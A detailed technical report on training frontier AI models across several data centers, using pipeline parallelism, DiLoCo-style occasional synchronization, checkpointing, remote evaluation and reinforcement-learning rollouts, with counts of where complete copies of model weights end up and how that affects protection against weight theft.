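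The 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's calculation would need 6,000 Tbit/s between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. The whole network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for building the data centers. Nobody has built such a network, and Epoch AI left out the cost of the amplifiers along the route, which it considered minor. Still, the calculation suggests that bandwidth is unlikely to force developers to give up synchronous training between sites. Methods that synchronize sites only occasionally are mainly meant for slower links.

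### Splitting the model between sites

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. In a model with 100 layers, site A could hold layers 1 to 50 and site B layers 51 to 100. Site A runs a batch of text through its half and sends the results, called activations, to site B. Site B completes the calculation, measures the error and sends gradients for those activations back to site A. Each site then updates only its own layers.

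In the example run, each 1,000-chip replica would have 500 chips at each site. The two sites together would still hold 100 complete copies, but neither would hold a complete copy on its own. Data parallelism would continue inside each site, where the gradients would be averaged across the 100 half-models.

RAND's warning about stolen fractions of a model applies here too, so theft from either site is still a security risk. Half of a model split by layers is probably less useful to a thief than half of one split by experts, because it lacks either the layers that process the input text or the ones that produce the answer. The thief would have to train replacements, which could cost far less than training the whole model.

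Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), who describe *GeoPipe*, a training system built on Huawei's chips, suggest that a company could protect its training data by keeping the model's first and last layers on its own premises and renting a public cloud for the rest. The cloud provider would then also never hold the whole model.

#### Why delay stalls a pipeline

To keep all stages of a pipeline busy, the software splits each batch into many small microbatches and feeds them through one after another. The standard schedule alternates between forward and backward calculations. In GeoPipe's example, a stage can't start forward work on microbatch 3 until it has finished backward work on microbatch 1, which requires results from the other site. While the stage waits, its chips sit idle, and engineers call these gaps bubbles.

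An idle gap, or bubble, delays the next microbatch, which creates another bubble further along. Chen and colleagues showed that the standard schedule contains a chain of dependent tasks that crosses the link more times as the number of microbatches grows. Pipeline parallelism therefore incurs the delay between sites many times per step, compared with about once for data parallelism.

Limited bandwidth adds to the problem. In a configuration that Chen and colleagues considered realistic, each transfer between sites is about 1 GB. Sending it over a link of 105 gigabits per second takes about twice as long as the 38 milliseconds a stage needs for its forward calculation, so later transfers queue behind earlier ones.

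#### What CrossPipe and GeoPipe achieved

CrossPipe reorganizes the work to fill the gaps. It measures how long each calculation takes and how slow the link is, then searches for the task order that finishes soonest without exceeding the chips' memory. Chen and colleagues tested it on 32 NVIDIA chips with a model built from layers the size of those in Llama 3 70B. All the chips were in one Swiss supercomputer, and the software imitated a second data center by slowing some connections.

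At the lowest bandwidth tested, CrossPipe cut the time per step by up to 33.6% compared with standard schedules, and by up to 21.9% compared with the same schedules with improved communication.

CrossPipe slowed down less with long delays than with low bandwidth. With twice the memory for activations and larger batches, it took 0.115 seconds per microbatch under a long delay, about the same as the 0.118 seconds for the best standard schedule without any delay. With low bandwidth, the best result was 0.144 seconds, about a fifth slower. Under the worst conditions, training across four imitated sites, each with a quarter of the model, was about 23% slower than training across two.

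Dai and colleagues used GeoPipe to train models with 13 billion and 72 billion parameters on 64 chips in three data centers, linked by a real optical network with a 3.2 Tbit/s connection over 120 km. The eight chips in each machine split each layer's calculations, and each of the eight machines ran one stage of the pipeline. The system therefore held a single replica of the model, and no data center had all of it.

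GeoPipe starts more forward calculations early, so that a stage has work to do while it waits. Each extra one covers a delay as long as the average of a forward and a backward calculation, but the chips have to store its activations, so memory limits how many can be started. Compared with a standard schedule on the same sites, Dai and colleagues reduced the share of idle time by up to 79% and the time per step by about 9%. These figures don't show how much slower GeoPipe was than a single data center. The fiber delay over 120 km is also only 0.6 milliseconds, about a tenth of the minimum between the Fairwater sites.

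#### Why developers would still choose data parallelism

Chen and colleagues argue that pipeline parallelism is generally the better choice between data centers, and newer work on distant sites often starts from the same view. *GeoTrain* (2026) uses it because communication is needed only at the boundaries between stages. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) notes that activations are typically much smaller than a full model's gradients.

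That advantage depends on batch size. Chen and colleagues calculated that the gradients of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 685 billion parameters, are 182 times larger than the activations for one round of microbatches. But a training step has many rounds, and each sends new activations, while the gradients cross the link only once. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3's largest batch as 63 million tokens. At each boundary between layers, the model produces 7,168 numbers per token, so at 2 bytes each, a full step would send about 0.9 TB of activations in each direction. The gradients total about 1.4 TB, so the pipeline would save only about a third of the traffic.

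Pipelines can also spread their traffic over the whole step, which helps on slow links. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with the largest Llama 3 model, pipeline parallelism was 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism on a link of 4 GB per second. The advantage became negligible above 1,024 GB per second, or about 8 Tbit/s. By Epoch AI's figures, a single pair of fibers can carry well over that. A frontier developer with its own cables would therefore gain little speed from a pipeline, and its reason for choosing one would have to be protecting the weights.

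A pipeline would also make the run more fragile. When a group of chips failed during the Gemini 2.5 run, the rest continued at about 97% of normal speed because they still had the complete model. If a site holding half the layers fails, the other site can't continue. The developer could keep a spare copy of those layers at the other site, but then that site would hold the whole model.

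## What changes when sites synchronize only occasionally?

The link between the sites has to carry far less data, but every site still holds a complete copy of the weights. The system also keeps a shared model that combines the sites' work, which adds at least one more copy. Google researchers developed the best-known of these low-communication training methods, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used them to train a frontier model.

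### One round of DiLoCo

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, introduced the method that most later work builds on. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication. The number of training steps between synchronizations is called H. Suppose two sites start from a shared model in which a particular weight is 0.500, and they synchronize every 500 steps, so H is 500.

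1. Each site copies the shared model and trains its copy for 500 steps on its own data, without contacting the other site. The weight ends up at 0.470 at site A and 0.450 at site B.
2. Each site subtracts its result from the shared starting point, which gives 0.030 at site A and 0.050 at site B.
3. The sites exchange these differences and average them, which gives 0.040.
4. A separate "outer" optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model. In the simplest version it subtracts the average, so the shared weight becomes 0.460.
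5. Both sites replace their own copies with the updated shared model and begin the next round.

With k sites, the average difference is Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)] / k, where θ is the shared model at the start of the round and θ₁ to θₖ are the sites' weights at the end of it. The simplest update is new θ = θ − η × Δ, where η is the outer learning rate. If η is 1, the new shared model is the average of the sites' models. That version performed poorly in the experiments, so DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which also continues part of the movement from earlier rounds.

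Inside each site, the chips still train in lockstep. DiLoCo only changes what happens between sites.

Douillard and colleagues tested the method on a 150-million-parameter model with eight workers, each standing in for a site. With H at 500, the workers communicated 500 times less than in lockstep training. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for lockstep training on the same amount of data. Longer rounds made the model somewhat worse, with perplexity 2.9% higher when H was 1,000 than when it was 50.

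The largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, and the trillion-parameter example model is 2,500 times larger. The eight workers started from a model that had already trained for 24,000 steps, although starting from scratch made little difference.

### Sending the updates in pieces

The original method sends nothing for most of a round, then sends everything at once while the chips sit idle. With ten-second steps and H at 500, the example model's sites would compute for 5,000 seconds and then exchange 2 TB. Limiting the exchange to 5% of the computing time, or 250 seconds, would require a 64 Gbit/s link that would go unused for the rest of the round.

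Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, removed most of the pause. They divided the model into fragments that synchronize at different times, let the chips keep training during the exchange, and compressed each number in the updates to 4 bits. In their simulation, a link of 1 to 5 Gbit/s was enough to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, even for a 100-billion-parameter model, while lockstep training needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The models they actually trained had at most 4 billion parameters.

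Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, examined whether DiLoCo gets worse as models grow. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, used the results to predict the best settings for larger ones, and checked the predictions at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. DiLoCo did better relative to lockstep training as the models grew, and at the two largest sizes it reached a lower error while communicating over 100 times less.

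### Decoupled DiLoCo

In those versions of DiLoCo, a site that breaks down can still hold up the others at the next synchronization. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026) describes a version in which the groups of chips, called learners, work without waiting for each other. A separate program, the syncer, holds the shared model and collects the learners' work.

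The team divided the model into 24 fragments and set H to 24, so the learners synchronize one fragment at every step and the whole model every 24 steps. For each fragment, the syncer waits for a minimum number of learners to report (only one in most tests), then allows a short grace period for others. It merges the learners' versions of the fragment, giving more weight to learners that processed more text, and sends the updated fragment back. A learner that misses a round catches up later.

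Google's main argument for this design is that it tolerates failures. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each chip failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Training with eight learners reached a goodput of 88%. The announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares this with 27% for conventional training, but that figure is for a system that can't continue with its remaining chips. Google's own software can, and the simulated figure for such a system is 58%. At 150,000 chips, which is closer to the size of current clusters, the gap is only 98% against 88%, and Google reported 93% for the actual Gemini 2.5 run.

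The models trained with occasional synchronization were about as good as those trained in lockstep. At 9 billion parameters, the largest size in the quality comparison, they averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for lockstep training, and 55.3 on image tests, against 56.2.

In Google's largest published run with the method, eight learners in four regions of the United States trained a 12-billion-parameter model. One learner was in the Midwest, two were in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. They used 2 to 5 Gbit/s of ordinary network capacity between regions and ran at about the same speed as eight learners in one data center. Lockstep training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived because it had not reserved extra bandwidth, which a developer planning a large lockstep run would do.

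#### The 0.84 Gbit/s figure

Google's announcement also compares 0.84 Gbit/s for Decoupled DiLoCo with 198 Gbit/s for lockstep training. Both numbers come from a simulation in which eight data centers train a 5-billion-parameter model, with one-second steps and chips that are busy 95% of the time. Sending 5 billion weights at 4 bits each, or 20 gigabits, over 24 seconds takes 0.83 Gbit/s, which nearly matches the simulated figure for Decoupled DiLoCo.

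Part of the bandwidth saving comes from compression. If Decoupled DiLoCo sent 16 bits per weight, it would need 3.3 Gbit/s, about 60 times less than lockstep training instead of 236 times less.

The same arithmetic gives the bandwidth for the example model. The table assumes two sites, ten-second steps and an exchange spread evenly over the whole round.

| Training method | H | Bits per weight | Bandwidth needed each way |
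|---|---|---|---|
| Lockstep | 1 | 16 | 1,600 Gbit/s |
| Occasional synchronization | 24 | 16 | 67 Gbit/s |
| Occasional synchronization | 24 | 4 | 17 Gbit/s |
| Occasional synchronization | 500 | 16 | 3.2 Gbit/s |
| Occasional synchronization | 500 | 4 | 0.8 Gbit/s |

The 3.2 Gbit/s figure assumes that H = 500 works for a trillion-parameter model, which nobody has shown publicly. Charles and colleagues mostly used H = 30, and Decoupled DiLoCo uses H = 24. Tens of Gbit/s is therefore the better-supported estimate for a frontier model.

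#### Has anyone trained a frontier model this way?

No developer has said that it trained a frontier model with only occasional synchronization between sites. In April 2026, Douillard called tight synchronization "highly effective for today's state-of-the-art models" and said that Google was exploring other approaches for future ones. This is consistent with Dean's earlier statement that Google's largest runs work synchronously. A company could use occasional synchronization without announcing it, but public tests of the method are still far from frontier size.

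Some groups outside Google have trained larger models than those in Google's published tests. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper cites Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet without having to trust each other. That is still about one-fourteenth the size of the example model.

### Counting the copies

If the example run's 100 copies are split equally between two sites, each site still has 50 after a switch to DiLoCo. The copies within a site are identical, but they differ slightly from those at the other site, and the shared model is a third version.

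The differences between the sites' versions of the weights offer little protection against theft. If the sites synchronize every 500 steps (H = 500) and each step takes ten seconds, their versions diverge for at most 83 minutes before both sites start again from the same weights. Charles and colleagues evaluate the shared model as the result of a DiLoCo run, but a thief who takes either site's version gets almost the same model.

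In the original and streaming versions, each site also keeps the shared model and the outer optimizer's running values. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues count five stored numbers per weight instead of three. At 4 bytes each, the training state of the example model grows from 12 TB to 20 TB, and each of the two sites holds a full copy. Developers can move the additional 8 TB from the chips' memory to the ordinary memory of the host machines.

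Decoupled DiLoCo keeps the shared model in the syncer, which runs on ordinary servers without AI chips and is split into shards, one per learner. The paper doesn't specify where those servers are, but its bandwidth simulation assumes that the data centers pass updates around a ring, which would be consistent with placing one shard near each learner. The shards combine their fragments with an all-reduce, an operation that gives every participant the full result, so each shard may well hold the entire shared model.

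| Arrangement of the example run | Complete copies in chip memory | Where the shared model is | Sites with a complete copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockstep | 100 | No separate shared model | 2 |
| DiLoCo or Streaming DiLoCo | 100 | At both sites | 2 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, a shard beside each learner | 100 | Whole or in parts at both sites | 2 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, syncer in a separate facility | 100 | At the third site | 3 |

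The last arrangement would be easy to overlook in a security plan, because the most up-to-date version of the whole model would be in a room of ordinary servers that doesn't look like an AI training site. A shard also keeps running when its learner drops out, so a site could keep receiving the shared weights after its AI chips have left the run.

Each learner also copies its model to the memory of its host machines after every step, so the syncer can collect fragments without interrupting the chips. When the system saves a checkpoint, the syncer and every participating learner save their own versions of the model, so a checkpoint with eight learners contains up to nine complete models.

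Some systems add a layer between the sites and the shared model. In HALoS, an earlier method described in *GeoMesh* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), each region has a server with its own regional model, and a global server holds the main one. With four regions, that adds five copies of the weights to those on the chips. If one region has two sites and the others have one each, a global server in a separate place is a sixth site to protect.

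### Would lower bandwidth lead to many more sites?

Occasional synchronization matters most for places without fast dedicated cables, like rented data centers or older campuses.

According to Google's Douillard, one advantage of the method is that it can use spare computing capacity wherever it is and mix different generations of chips. The team tested the use of spare capacity in a simulation with a 2-billion-parameter model. Four learners trained throughout, and others joined for part of the run, as if chips became free at night. When the number of learners temporarily rose to 16, training took 62% of the original time and the model was about as good.

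These temporary learners are the most worrying feature of the design for security. A learner that joins has to get the complete weights and optimizer state from another learner. A site that contributes chips for one night therefore needs the same protection as a permanent one, and its operator has to make sure that no copy of this data remains there the next morning.

The sites could also be small. One replica of the example model needs 1,000 chips, or about 2.7 megawatts at the power use per chip that Epoch AI assumes. In principle, 100 sites of that size could do the work of one 270-megawatt campus, and each would hold the whole model.

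Model quality limits how far a developer can take occasional synchronization. Charles and colleagues compared the final error of DiLoCo and lockstep training for different numbers of replicas, each of which could be a site. A positive number means DiLoCo had the higher error.

| Model size | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
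| 550 million parameters | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion parameters | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Adding replicas made the result worse at every model size, though the penalty shrank as the models grew. The penalty for eight replicas might disappear in a frontier model, but nobody has published a test at that scale. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a 2-billion-parameter model did about equally well with two, four and eight learners, but with 16 its average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 33.6. The team expects larger models and more training data to help.

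Douillard, Feng and colleagues tested up to 64 workers in 2023. Each additional worker brought its own data and computing power, but going from 16 to 64 gave no clear improvement, so a developer would have bought four times as many chips for almost no benefit.

Shin and colleagues tested the slowest links, emulating four regions connected at 580 to 940 Mbit/s with four GPUs of different types in one data center. With DiLoCo, the fastest GPU was idle for up to 86.7% of the time, mostly waiting for the network. Their system, GeoMesh, gives faster GPUs more work and reduces each update to one sign bit per number, plus an average size for each block of weights. It reached a target quality in about a third of the time or less. But the model had only 150 million parameters, and 1-bit updates raised the error of Decoupled DiLoCo's 2-billion-parameter model by 83%. The two systems use different optimizers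 and compression methods, so it isn't clear whether 1-bit updates would work for a large model.

A handful of additional sites is therefore realistic, and perhaps as many as 16, but hundreds of small sites remain speculative. Even a handful would be a significant change for a security plan designed for one or two sites.

### What the traffic between sites reveals

Someone who could read all the traffic between two sites might not need to break into either of them. The sites start from the same weights, and every later change to the shared model comes from the updates they exchange, so the current weights equal the starting weights plus all the updates since.

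In lockstep training, an outsider who knew the starting weights and the optimizer's settings could use the exchanged gradients to make the same weight changes as the sites. The outsider wouldn't need the training data and would need only a small fraction of the computing power, because calculating the gradients takes most of the computing power in training. With DiLoCo, the outsider would apply the averaged differences in the same way.

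An attacker could start from the random weights with which training began, or from any complete checkpoint saved later in the run. Old checkpoints are therefore more sensitive than they seem, because even an early one can be used to reconstruct the finished model if the attacker also has the optimizer's running values and a full record of the later traffic.

How much traffic an outsider would have to capture depends on the method. A 100-day run with ten-second steps has 864,000 steps.

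| Method for the example model | Exchanges in 100 days | Traffic in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep, 16 bits per weight | 864,000 | About 1.7 million TB |
| H = 500, 16 bits per weight | 1,728 | About 3,500 TB |
| H = 500, 4 bits per weight | 1,728 | About 860 TB |

Occasional synchronization makes a full record of the traffic between sites up to 2,000 times smaller. The record is just as revealing when the updates are compressed, because the sites themselves build the shared model from the compressed updates. When sites synchronize at every step, the larger volume of traffic offers little protection, because an outsider who could keep up with it could apply each update on arrival and then delete it.

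Some traffic is enough to reconstruct the model without an earlier copy of the weights. In Decoupled DiLoCo, learners send the syncer fragments of their weights, rather than differences, and receive updated weights in return. If the syncer is at a distant site, the link carries the complete model every 24 steps, or every four minutes if each step takes ten seconds. The fragments come from slightly different moments but would probably still make a working model. If each learner has a syncer shard beside it, the fragments stay inside the site, and the long link carries only the updates that the shards exchange.

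A learner rejoining after a long failure is more serious, because another learner sends it the weights and optimizer state in one transfer. For the example model, that transfer contains the full 12 TB training state. Lockstep systems can create similar traffic when a new replica joins or a failed one recovers from a distant copy.

Encrypting the link hides the contents of the traffic but not its volume or timing. An observer who sees about 2 TB cross the link every 83 minutes could estimate the size of the model, and a change in the pattern could show when a training run begins or ends.

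The traffic may also become readable in more places. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (Shah and Blier, 2026) proposes that network devices copy the sites' updates and add them together on the way, so that each site receives one combined stream. A device has to read the numbers to add them, so the model's data would be exposed in equipment outside every site's perimeter. Each device would hold at most 32 GB at a time, a small part of the example model, but all the updates for its site would pass through it. The proposal is only a design with simulations, and both authors work for the DoubleZero Foundation, whose network would carry such traffic.

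A complete record of the traffic between sites needs the same protection as the weights, whether the sites synchronize at every step or every 500 steps. This includes any logs and backups engineers keep for debugging, which could end up on less secure machines than the model.

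## Where do checkpoints, evaluation and reinforcement learning put further copies?

Checkpoints add copies in the memory of the host machines and in long-term storage. Evaluation and reinforcement learning need complete copies on chips of their own. A developer could keep all of these at the training site, but at least two companies, ByteDance and the coding-tool maker Cursor, have sent weights to other data centers for this work. Complete copies can therefore leave a site even when the main training run takes place entirely there.

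### Checkpoints in several tiers

Hardware fails every few hours in clusters of tens of thousands of chips, according to *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing* (Messer and Kakurin, 2025), a post by two Google engineers. Customers of Google's cloud could previously save a checkpoint only every 30 minutes and needed up to 30 minutes to reload it. Each failure wiped out about 15 minutes of work on average and added a wait of up to 30 minutes. With one failure every five hours, a run would lose up to 15% of its time.

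Google's newer design shortens both delays by keeping checkpoints in several places, or tiers:

1. Each machine saves its part of the checkpoint to a RAM disk, a section of its own memory that software can use like a disk.
2. A program called the Replicator makes sure that one or more other machines in the cluster have the same data. It picks a nearby machine for speed and one in a different group of chips, which is less likely to fail at the same time.
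3. At longer intervals, the Replicator copies a checkpoint to Cloud Storage, Google's service for storing files outside the training cluster.

After a failure, the software first looks for the latest complete checkpoint in the machines' memory and downloads one from Cloud Storage only if it finds none. Messer and Kakurin report that thousands of machines can recover in under a minute. In a run on 35,000 chips, the design raised goodput by 6.59%.

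The second tier often requires no copying. With data parallelism, machines in different replicas already save identical data, so the Replicator pairs these machines and only checks that their files match. It also sends each piece of data to Cloud Storage once, however many replicas saved it, so a run with 100 replicas stores one checkpoint there per backup.

*Multi-tier checkpointing*, a guide to Google's open-source training software MaxText, gives an example with a local save every ten steps and a backup every 30 minutes. The table applies those settings to the example model, assuming each step takes ten seconds.

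| Where the weights are | How often the software writes them | How long they stay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip memory | Every 10 seconds | Until the next step |
| Memory of the host machine | Every 100 seconds | Until all machines have saved a newer checkpoint |
| Memory of another machine in the cluster | After local saves, if no identical copy exists | Until all machines have saved a newer checkpoint |
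| Cloud Storage | Every 30 minutes | Until the developer deletes them |

Checkpoints in host memory stay in the same machines as the chips, but there can be many of them. MaxText's guidance is to make each RAM disk twice as large as the machine's share of a checkpoint. At 12 TB per checkpoint, each replica of the example model would need 24 TB of host memory, and 100 replicas could hold up to 200 complete checkpoints. The RAM disk's contents remain when the training software stops, so ending a run doesn't by itself erase the weights.

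Copies accumulate in the Cloud Storage tier. Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing* recommends backing up at most once every 30 minutes and warns that the system never deletes the backups. A 100-day run with a backup every 30 minutes would leave 4,800 checkpoints, or about 58,000 TB for the example model.

Few developers would pay to store all of that. Google Cloud's sample cleanup command is set to keep 24 hourly, 7 daily and 5 weekly backups, and every monthly one indefinitely. That would leave about 40 checkpoints, or 480 TB, at the end of a 100-day run. But the command as printed only lists the files it would delete, and it deletes them only if the developer adds an option.

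The storage may also be far from the chips. MaxText's instructions require a storage location that covers a whole region or several regions, not just the zone where the chips are. If the developer chooses several regions, a run at a single site stores checkpoints hundreds of miles apart.

### Recovering from memory in the Gemini runs

Google had already moved away from periodic saving for Gemini Ultra. *Gemini* reports that regularly saving the weights to storage in the cluster would have made high goodput impossible at that scale. Google instead recovered from intact replicas in memory, which raised goodput from 85% to 97%.

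This method could reduce the number of saved checkpoints, because a developer no longer needs a recent one on disk each time a machine breaks. Saving once a day instead of every 30 minutes would cut the 4,800 backups in the example to 100.

This recovery method can't reduce the copies in memory, because it depends on them. If a group of chips fails, its part of the model has to exist somewhere else, so the run needs at least two complete sets of the training state. A developer who sharded the weights across the whole cluster to store them only once could recover only from a saved checkpoint.

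Google almost certainly kept some checkpoints, since a developer needs a stored model for the later stages of training and for serving customers. *Gemini* doesn't say that Google stopped saving them altogether or dropped the final ones. Google also expected faulty chips to corrupt a calculation every week or two, and it found those chips by repeating earlier calculations exactly. That requires the weights from before the error, so Google probably kept some older versions too.

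### Evaluating unfinished models at ByteDance

The best public measurements of where checkpoints go come from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 training-job records from a 90-day period. They selected five representative jobs that used 70% of the total GPU time and each ran on about 4,000 to 20,000 GPUs. The largest models had trillions of parameters.

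The five jobs saved checkpoints of 1 to 10 TB every 200 or 500 steps, which works out to one every 28 minutes to two hours. The storage system keeps three copies of each file by default. For files that thousands of machines read at startup, such as shared layers of the model, the engineers temporarily raise this to as many as 128.

#### Why the checkpoints leave the training site

ByteDance tests its models during training, because the usual measures of training progress can look stable while a model is losing abilities. Typically, about every thousand steps, it runs a recent checkpoint on a set of benchmark tasks.

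These tests run on separate clusters, often in other data centers. Running them on the training chips would interrupt a job in which thousands of GPUs have to work in lockstep. The tests also run well on older, cheaper hardware, which ByteDance installs wherever it has power and space. Both reasons could also apply to a developer that trains at a single site.

During one 30-day period, ByteDance ran 3,589 of these evaluations for 19 training jobs, about 120 a day, and found 156 serious regressions. After a regression, engineers may return to an earlier checkpoint, which is another reason to keep old ones. The copies in chip memory would not help, because all replicas contain the same faulty weights.

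#### What one evaluation copies

For one large model that handles text, images and video, Chen, Wang and colleagues measured the data involved in a single evaluation:

1. The evaluation cluster reads about 2.6 TB of checkpoint data from the remote data center.
2. It assembles the pieces into complete models, drops the optimizer state and saves 1.7 TB of files in a standard format for running models.
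3. It rearranges the weights to fit its own chips and saves another 1.4 TB.
4. It loads the result onto the chips and runs the tests.

The evaluation site therefore has the weights in two stored forms and in chip memory. The files from the second step would be especially convenient for a thief, because common software can read them as they are.

The first two steps of fetching the checkpoint took just over two hours, although a connection of about 60 Gbit/s could have carried 2.6 TB in six minutes. More than 60% of the pieces in the checkpoint were smaller than 16 KB, and each request needed several round trips of about 100 milliseconds. If the ratio of distance to round-trip time that NVIDIA measured between Chicago and Ashburn applies here, 100 milliseconds corresponds to about 5,000 km.

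While the engineers waited for results, training continued on models that had already gone wrong. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that these delays wasted 2.6 million GPU hours over the 30 days.

The solution was to send the checkpoint earlier. As soon as the training job starts saving a checkpoint that is due for evaluation, the storage system copies the necessary parts to the evaluation cluster. This cut the average time to assemble the models by 76% and saved nearly 2 million GPU hours. The evaluation site therefore stores a copy of the checkpoint as well as the files made from it.

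This is direct evidence that checkpoints move between sites in ordinary development. It comes from one company, and others may keep their evaluation clusters closer to the training chips. But the savings show how much a developer gains by placing a copy near the machines that need it.

### Reinforcement learning

After the main training run, called pre-training, developers improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and software or another model scores the attempts. The developers then adjust the weights to make successful behavior more likely, and the cycle repeats.

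Reinforcement learning usually uses two groups of chips. The trainer updates the weights, and the rollout workers run the current model to generate attempts, called rollouts. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about ByteDance's system for moving weights between the two groups, notes that generating rollouts can take more than 90% of the total time. Developers therefore add many chips that only run the model.

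Each group of rollout workers holds a complete copy of the weights, which is 2 TB for the example model. Every group needs a new copy after each update, typically every few minutes to tens of minutes. Because reinforcement learning comes late in development, these are copies of a nearly finished model and are more valuable to a thief than most pre-training checkpoints.

#### Rollouts in other data centers

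Rollout groups don't have to stay synchronized with each other or the trainer, so distance affects them less than it affects pre-training. Ye and colleagues give two reasons for placing them in other data centers. Those sites may have spare capacity, and companies buy GPUs in batches, so the chips best suited to running models may not be where the trainer is.

In a test of TensorHub between two data centers, 16 GPUs in the first trained a 9-billion-parameter model and 8 GPUs in the second generated rollouts. One rollout group fetched the new weights over the link, and the other three copied them from that group inside the second data center. Each training step took 60 seconds, compared with 68 when every group used the link. The second site therefore received a new copy of the entire model about once a minute. ByteDance uses TensorHub in production, but this test was small.

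According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained Composer 2, a model with about a trillion parameters, using GPUs in three regions. Rollout clusters in the United States and Europe received new weights after every training step. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran these clusters, so the arrangement added both new locations and a new organization with access. Cursor also sent checkpoints across regions to evaluate the model during training.

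Sending a trillion-parameter model to another continent every few minutes would normally require a very fast link. In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 87.5 minutes for one full transfer between two of Amazon's cloud regions through ordinary cloud storage. But reinforcement learning changes the weights so slightly that most of them round to the same stored value. In the six open models that Jiang and colleagues examined, only 0.6% to 1.2% of the stored 2-byte values changed at each step, so the trainer can send only the changed values, called a delta.

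For Composer 2, the compressed deltas were a few gigabytes each. Fireworks AI's *frontier rl is cheaper than you think* gives an average size of 20.3 GiB for a 1,024 GiB model (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte). Fireworks AI sells this service, but Jiang and colleagues' measurements make the size plausible. The table lists tests of the same approach across more distant regions with smaller models.

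| System | Model size | Where the rollout groups ran | Time between updates | Data sent per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorHub test | 9 billion parameters | One other data center | About 1 minute | About 20 GB, the whole model |
| Composer 2 | About 1 trillion parameters | United States and Europe | One training step | A few gigabytes |
| Fireworks AI's example | 1,024 GiB | Several regions | One training step | 20.3 GiB on average, with occasional full copies |
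| *AuroraRL* (2026) | 8 billion parameters | Up to four regions on three continents | One training step | About 0.2 GB |

For the example model, sending a full 2 TB update every ten minutes would require about 27 Gbit/s. Sending only 2% of the update would require about 0.5 Gbit/s, compared with 1,600 Gbit/s for pre-training in lockstep at two sites. A developer without a dedicated long-distance cable could therefore put rollout groups in many data centers.

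#### The copies behind the deltas

A site that receives only small updates can still hold a full copy of the model. In Cursor's system, the trainer uploads the deltas to shared cloud storage, and each rollout cluster downloads them and rebuilds the complete weights. The clusters don't need a direct connection to the trainer.

Fireworks AI describes uploading a full checkpoint to shared storage at regular intervals and deltas in between, so the storage also holds a complete copy. Over 50 steps, the method sent 94% less data than 50 full transfers would have, which suggests it sent two full checkpoints and 48 deltas. Anyone who can read that storage, and decrypt the files if necessary, can rebuild the latest model without access to any GPU.

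The trainer also has to store the previous version of the weights to identify what has changed. In Jiang and colleagues' system, the host machines at the training site keep this as one extra copy, about 3% to 4% larger than the model's checkpoint.

Temporary rollout groups are harder to track. When ByteDance has spare GPUs, its software can start extra groups on them, then shut the groups down without warning when another job needs the chips. Like the temporary learners in Decoupled DiLoCo, these groups can leave weights behind, and here the software has no chance to erase the weights first.

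TensorHub's designers built it for speed, but it could also help track copies of the weights. A central server records which groups hold which version, so that new groups can find a copy. A security team could use the same list to find the current copies, as long as nobody moves weights by other means.

#### Keeping rollouts near the trainer

Other developers have avoided long-distance transfers. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a trainer and rollout groups that run on separate GPUs but share a fast network. The trainer sends the weights to the rollout GPUs without storing them along the way. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported updating a trillion-parameter model across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds, while sending all the weights each time.

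Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't require a second site, but Microsoft lists it among the workloads its network can distribute across the Fairwater sites. The company hasn't said whether any customer runs the trainer at one site and the rollout groups at the other.

### A ledger for the example model

The ledger below compares the example model at one site and at two. Pre-training uses 100 replicas, split equally between the sites in the second case. Stored checkpoints follow Google's sample cleanup schedule, and each counts once, however many disks hold it. The evaluation figures cover the copies made to test one checkpoint using ByteDance's procedure.

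The reinforcement learning figures come from the largest test by Ye and colleagues, which used a trillion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs. The trainer had 768 GPUs and the separate rollout groups had 256. Each copy of the weights took 16 GPUs, so the trainer held 48 copies and the rollout groups held 16. In the two-site case, site A has the trainer, while site B runs the evaluation, generates the rollouts and keeps a second set of backups.

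| Type of copy | One site | Two sites (A + B) | Does pre-training at two sites force the copies at B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training replicas in chip memory | 100 | 50 + 50 | Yes, with data parallelism |
| Recovery checkpoints in host memory | Up to 200 | Up to 100 + 100 | No, but without them B would recover more slowly |
| Saved checkpoints | 40 | 40 + 40 | No, the second set is a backup |
| Evaluation of one checkpoint | 3 | 0 + 4 | No |
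| Reinforcement learning trainer | 48 | 48 + 0 | B has none |
| Rollout groups | 16 | 0 + 16 | No |
| Shared storage for weight updates | 0 | 1 + 0 | B has none |

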